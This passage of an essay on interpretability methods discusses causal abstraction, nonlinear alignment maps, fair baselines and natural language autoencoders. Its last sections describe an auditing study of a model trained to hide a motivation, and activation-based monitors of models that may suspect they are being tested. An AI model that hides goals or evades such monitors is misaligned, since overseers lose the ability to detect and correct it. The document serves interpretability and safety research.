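The algorithm now has the names Juana and Kristi but treats the first person as the giver, so it outputs "Kristi". The network should also output "Kristi". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of held-out tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Researchers usually train φ by gradient descent to make the outputs match.

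If φ is a rotation, the third step swaps the two activations' components along a few fixed directions, so the procedure tests a linear account. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear.

### Why an unrestricted map can always succeed

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function, a network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task. The proof needs five assumptions:

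| Assumption | Why the proof needs it |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are | Most activation values never occur naturally, so the map can use them freely |
| Different inputs give different states at every layer | The state identifies the input |
| At every layer, some state leads to each possible output | The map can always pick a state that gives the required answer |
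| The algorithm's variables fit into the layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer | The spare neuron can carry information about the input forward |
| The network solves the task | Without an intervention, its output already matches the algorithm's |

A small invented network shows how a map can succeed too easily. The network decides whether two bits are equal. At the layer under study, it has only assigned each input an arbitrary number: 7 for 00, 3 for 01, 5 for 10 and 2 for 11. Later layers look up that number in a table, which gives "equal" for 7 and 2 and "different" for 3 and 5.

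Suppose the proposed algorithm copies the first bit into v and then compares v with the second bit. To test it, we run the network on 00 but replace v with its value for 10. The algorithm then compares 1 with 0 and returns "different". In the network, the alignment map turns 7 into the pair (0, 0). We replace the first entry with 1, and the inverse map turns (1, 0) into 5. The network's table also gives "different" for 5.

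All 16 combinations of base and source agree, so the accuracy is 100%. But only the alignment map separates the two bits, using a table that is not part of the network. With the same map, an algorithm that copies the second bit instead would also score 100%.

The proof uses the same idea on a larger scale. The map in effect identifies the input, computes the algorithm's variables and stores them in separate coordinates. After the exchange, φ⁻¹ maps the result to a state from which the later layers produce the required output. The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting.

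Sensitive layers probably make this easier. Near zero in the tanh map, moving the starting value by 0.02 can switch the final output, so an alignment map could produce the required output while barely changing the activation. Requiring the edited activation to stay close to the original is therefore a weak safeguard in sensitive regions, where people have the most reason to try nonlinear methods.

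### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, because they don't solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues tested them too. They trained nonlinear maps at the middle layer of randomly initialised Pythia models, with 31 to 410 million parameters, to match the algorithm for givers and receivers. Accuracy reached 100% at every model size, even though untrained models can't have learned the algorithm.

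The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. The accuracy of rotations roughly followed the model's own performance and came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. An eight-layer nonlinear map, by contrast, scored close to 100% throughout, including before training began.

This contrast seems to favour the linear account. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own task accuracy, so even a linear map may contribute some of the computation.

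Nonlinear maps can also hide where a computation happens. In another experiment, a small three-layer network received four short vectors and had to decide whether x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄ were both true or both false. Accuracy for the intermediate equalities dropped substantially at the third layer with rotations, but was nearly perfect at every layer with nonlinear maps. Even in untrained versions of this network, the most complex map exceeded 80% accuracy in the best of five runs.

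Perfect maps can be hard to learn, though. For an algorithm that copies x₁ and then computes the answer, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear map being too small. In the sentence task, accuracy was low when the training and test sentences used different names. The map may have learned which states make the later layers produce each training name, which would not help with new names.

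### Restricting the map

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map can miss variables that the network encodes nonlinearly, while an unrestricted map fits almost anything, and nobody has a principled way to choose between these extremes. They recommend using linear maps when there is reason to expect linear features, and otherwise explicitly trading off accuracy against complexity. Researchers had the same argument about probes several years earlier and did not resolve it.

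Interpreting language models may rarely require nonlinear maps. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use nonlinear representations. The paper counts features that need several dimensions, such as the weekday circle, as linear. This is a good reason to start with linear maps, but it's weaker evidence that nonlinear variables are rare, because most searches have used linear maps.

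Linearity alone isn't a sufficient safeguard either. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear alignment maps connect causally unrelated features and so imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations were too restrictive for some tasks, but maps that combined a rotation with a further linear transformation were more likely to make such false connections.

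Another option is to limit how much the map can amplify differences between activations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines representations through linear maps that can't lengthen any vector. Such a map can't turn a barely detectable difference into a large one. The limit applies only to the map, so the network's later layers can still amplify a small edit.

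*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions does not show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. To establish that, a researcher also has to divide the network's variables into separate blocks and match one block to each variable in the algorithm.

A practical compromise is to use an untrained network to set the limit. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only as training advanced, whereas the eight-layer map succeeded from the start. A researcher could therefore use the largest map that fails on the untrained network. This limit would depend on the type of map and the amount of training data, so it isn't a general measure of complexity, but it excludes maps that can produce the result without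 a trained network.

### A linearity claim that can fail

The linear baseline also needs a precise claim. Lee and colleagues want it to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset, and each of these can change the result. For example, GloVe, an older set of word vectors, solved 75% of analogies on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger one. "Gender" can mean the difference between "king" and "queen" in one study and assumptions about nurses in another. Some proofs that language models represent concepts linearly apply only to the last layer, where the activation feeds directly into the output, but researchers often cite them to support claims about middle layers.

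The Othello model shows how a badly defined feature can make a linear representation look nonlinear. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. Then

colour = m · t

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe reads m almost perfectly, but it can't multiply m by t, which helps to explain why it does so much worse on colour. A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication if the activation also contains t. It would then beat the linear probe easily on colour, although the extra computation would take place in the probe. Researchers did at first report that a model trained on Othello games represented the board nonlinearly.

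A testable claim might be that one direction, at layer 20 of a named model and at the final token of each statement, separates true from false statements in a named dataset. The researcher should say in advance what result would refute the claim, such as held-out accuracy below 90%, or more than two percentage points below a small nonlinear probe's.

### What each check can support

Researchers can make three kinds of claim for an alternative method. A claim about prediction is that the method gives correct answers on new cases. A claim about causation is that changing what the method identifies changes the network's behaviour as expected. A claim about mechanism is that the network itself carries out the steps the method describes. Each needs different evidence:

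| Check | What it helps to rule out | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, layers and tuning effort for both methods | A gain from extra information or a longer search | Prediction |
| Shuffled labels | Memorised examples or leaked test data | Prediction |
| Held-out contexts | Reliance on particular words or templates | Prediction, or causation if the test uses interventions |
| Interventions forecast in advance | Explanations fitted to a known result | Causation |
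| A complexity limit | A method that does the computation itself | Mechanism |
| An untrained network | A gain that doesn't depend on what the network learned | Mechanism |
| Results split by measured sensitivity | A general improvement mistaken for a better account of sensitive cases | Mechanism |
| Repetition across seeds and models | A result peculiar to one run or network | Whichever claim the researcher repeats |

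Tuning the alternative more than the linear baseline can be enough to make it look better. For example, a researcher might try 50 settings of the alternative on 400 test cases, each with a true accuracy of 70%. If the settings' errors are independent, the best one will score about 75% by luck. Real settings share many errors, so the effect is smaller, but the researcher should still choose the setting on separate validation data. The methods should also receive the same information, which the LSTM and the linear probe did not in the tests of displacement readouts.

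If a researcher shuffles labels independently for every example, any method should score at chance on held-out examples, and a higher score suggests a leak. This check doesn't measure memorisation very well. Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced for probes in 2019, give each word a random label that stays the same in the test set. A probe that does well on such a task can memorise words, so its success on the real task is less informative.

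To split results by sensitivity, the researcher first measures how strongly the later layers amplify a realistic push in each test case, without using either method's predictions. The researcher then compares the two methods separately on the high- and low-sensitivity cases. If an alternative works because it accounts for sensitivity, its advantage should be larger on the high-sensitivity cases. The main results for basin-based steering, Curveball steering and displacement readouts are averages over whole test sets, so we can't tell from them whether this happens.

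Forecasts are more convincing when they could easily have been wrong. Before the trajectory ran, Jones forecast how many steps a passage would take in the soft-token map. Forecasting what a feature in a language model will do is much harder. In a May 2026 update from Anthropic, Goel, Kauvar and Turner collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when they suppressed it. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to be the one that changed the answer. The rankings were scored so that 0 means the correct feature always came first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

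| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the output tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later features it influences | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Forecasts based only on the usual example texts were slightly better than chance. Information about later features helped more than information about output tokens, but even the best forecasts were far from perfect, and the test covered only ten groups. The features were still linear directions, so a better account of what a direction affects later in the network can improve a linear method. A fair baseline should include that improvement before anyone replaces it with a curve or a dynamical model.

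In one of their examples, a prediction led to a new experiment. Two features seemed to represent "green", but suppressing the first didn't change the answer to a question about the colour of grass. The first feature's later connections involved colour codes used in programming, so they predicted that it would matter for a question about the code for green. When they suppressed it, the answer to that question changed to the code for blue.

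Successful interventions still don't establish a mechanism, since many different steering vectors can have the same effect. Repeating a study strengthens the case for a mechanism only if the runs also agree on the explanation. If alignment maps trained from different random starts all score 95% but assign a variable to different parts of the activation, the runs replicate the score but not the proposed location. Researchers should also report the average and spread across runs, because reporting only the best run favours methods whose results vary most.

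### An invented comparison

Suppose a linear probe and a nonlinear alternative both read from one layer whether a statement is true. The following invented results come from 400 held-out statements whose activations are highly sensitive:

| | Alternative right | Alternative wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear right | 230 | 30 | 260 |
| Linear wrong | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Total | 300 | 100 | 400 |

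The alternative is right 75% of the time and the linear probe 65%. Since both methods saw the same statements, the 300 cases where they were both right or both wrong don't help to choose between them. McNemar's test uses only the other 100. If the methods were equally accurate, these cases should split about evenly, but the alternative won 70 and lost 30:

z = (70 − 30) / √(70 + 30) = 4

A z of 4 or more in either direction would occur by chance about six times in 100,000. The 95% interval for the gain is roughly 5 to 15 percentage points.

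This calculation assumes the cases are independent. If the 400 statements were really 100 statements in four paraphrases each, and each method gave the same result on all four, there would be only 25 informative cases and z would fall to 2.

The result supports the claim that the alternative predicts better, but it doesn't yet connect the gain to sensitivity. Suppose that on another 400 statements with low sensitivity, the linear probe is right on 340 and the alternative on 342. The gain is then specific to sensitive cases, as expected of a method based on basins or local dynamics. If the alternative also gained 10 points on the low-sensitivity statements, it would probably just be a better classifier.

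Suppose the researcher trains both methods again on activations from an untrained copy of the network, using the same statements and tuning effort. The linear probe gets 200 of the 400 sensitive statements right and the alternative gets 240, so the gain is again 10 points, even though this network has learned nothing about truth. The alternative may be combining words from the input in a way that the linear probe can't. The alternative's 75% accuracy on the trained network is still useful for prediction, but the 10-point gain is no longer evidence that the trained network uses the proposed mechanism.

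A smaller gain on the untrained network would be harder to interpret. If it were 3 points, the gain on the trained network would be 7 points larger, but the margin of error on that difference would also be about 7 points, assuming similar numbers of disagreements. The researcher would need more statements and several untrained networks to tell whether training matters.

None of these results is about causation. To test that, the researcher would have to use each method to predict which pushes change the model's answer, then apply the pushes and compare the predictions in the same way.

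### Turning activations into text

The most flexible alternatives in practical use translate activations into ordinary language. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool made from two copies of the model under study. The first copy writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

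A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. They found that the descriptions still became more informative during training in three Claude models. But the autoencoders sometimes invent details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the text. False claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to catch than errors like this, which readers can check against the text. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes instead of relying on single statements, and tries to confirm findings with other methods.

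The best evidence that the tool is useful comes from an auditing test. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Without access to the data that instilled the motivation, automated auditors identified it in 12–15% of attempts with the tool and in less than 3% without the tool, even when they had other interpretability tools. Anthropic trained the tool and the sparse autoencoders in this comparison only on generic data, so special training data doesn't explain the gain. But the tool used far more compute, because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. Even with the tool, most attempts failed, and the test used an artificial example of misalignment.

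Demand for such tools is growing anyway. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from seeking a full account of a model's mechanisms to safety work that could help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors need to inspect activations directly. Tools that turn activations into text now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a main defence.

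The same checks apply to these tools. The copy that writes the description is a capable language model, so it might infer a plausible motive instead of reading one from the activation. As a baseline, researchers could give another copy the conversation without the activation and ask it what the model is probably thinking. If it produced the same descriptions, the activation would have added little. Researchers could also test causation by deleting one claim from a description, such as a suspicion that the conversation is a test, and reconstructing the activation from both versions. The difference between the reconstructions is a steering vector. If the claim is accurate and affects the model's behaviour, subtracting that vector while the model runs should change the behaviour in a way researchers can predict.
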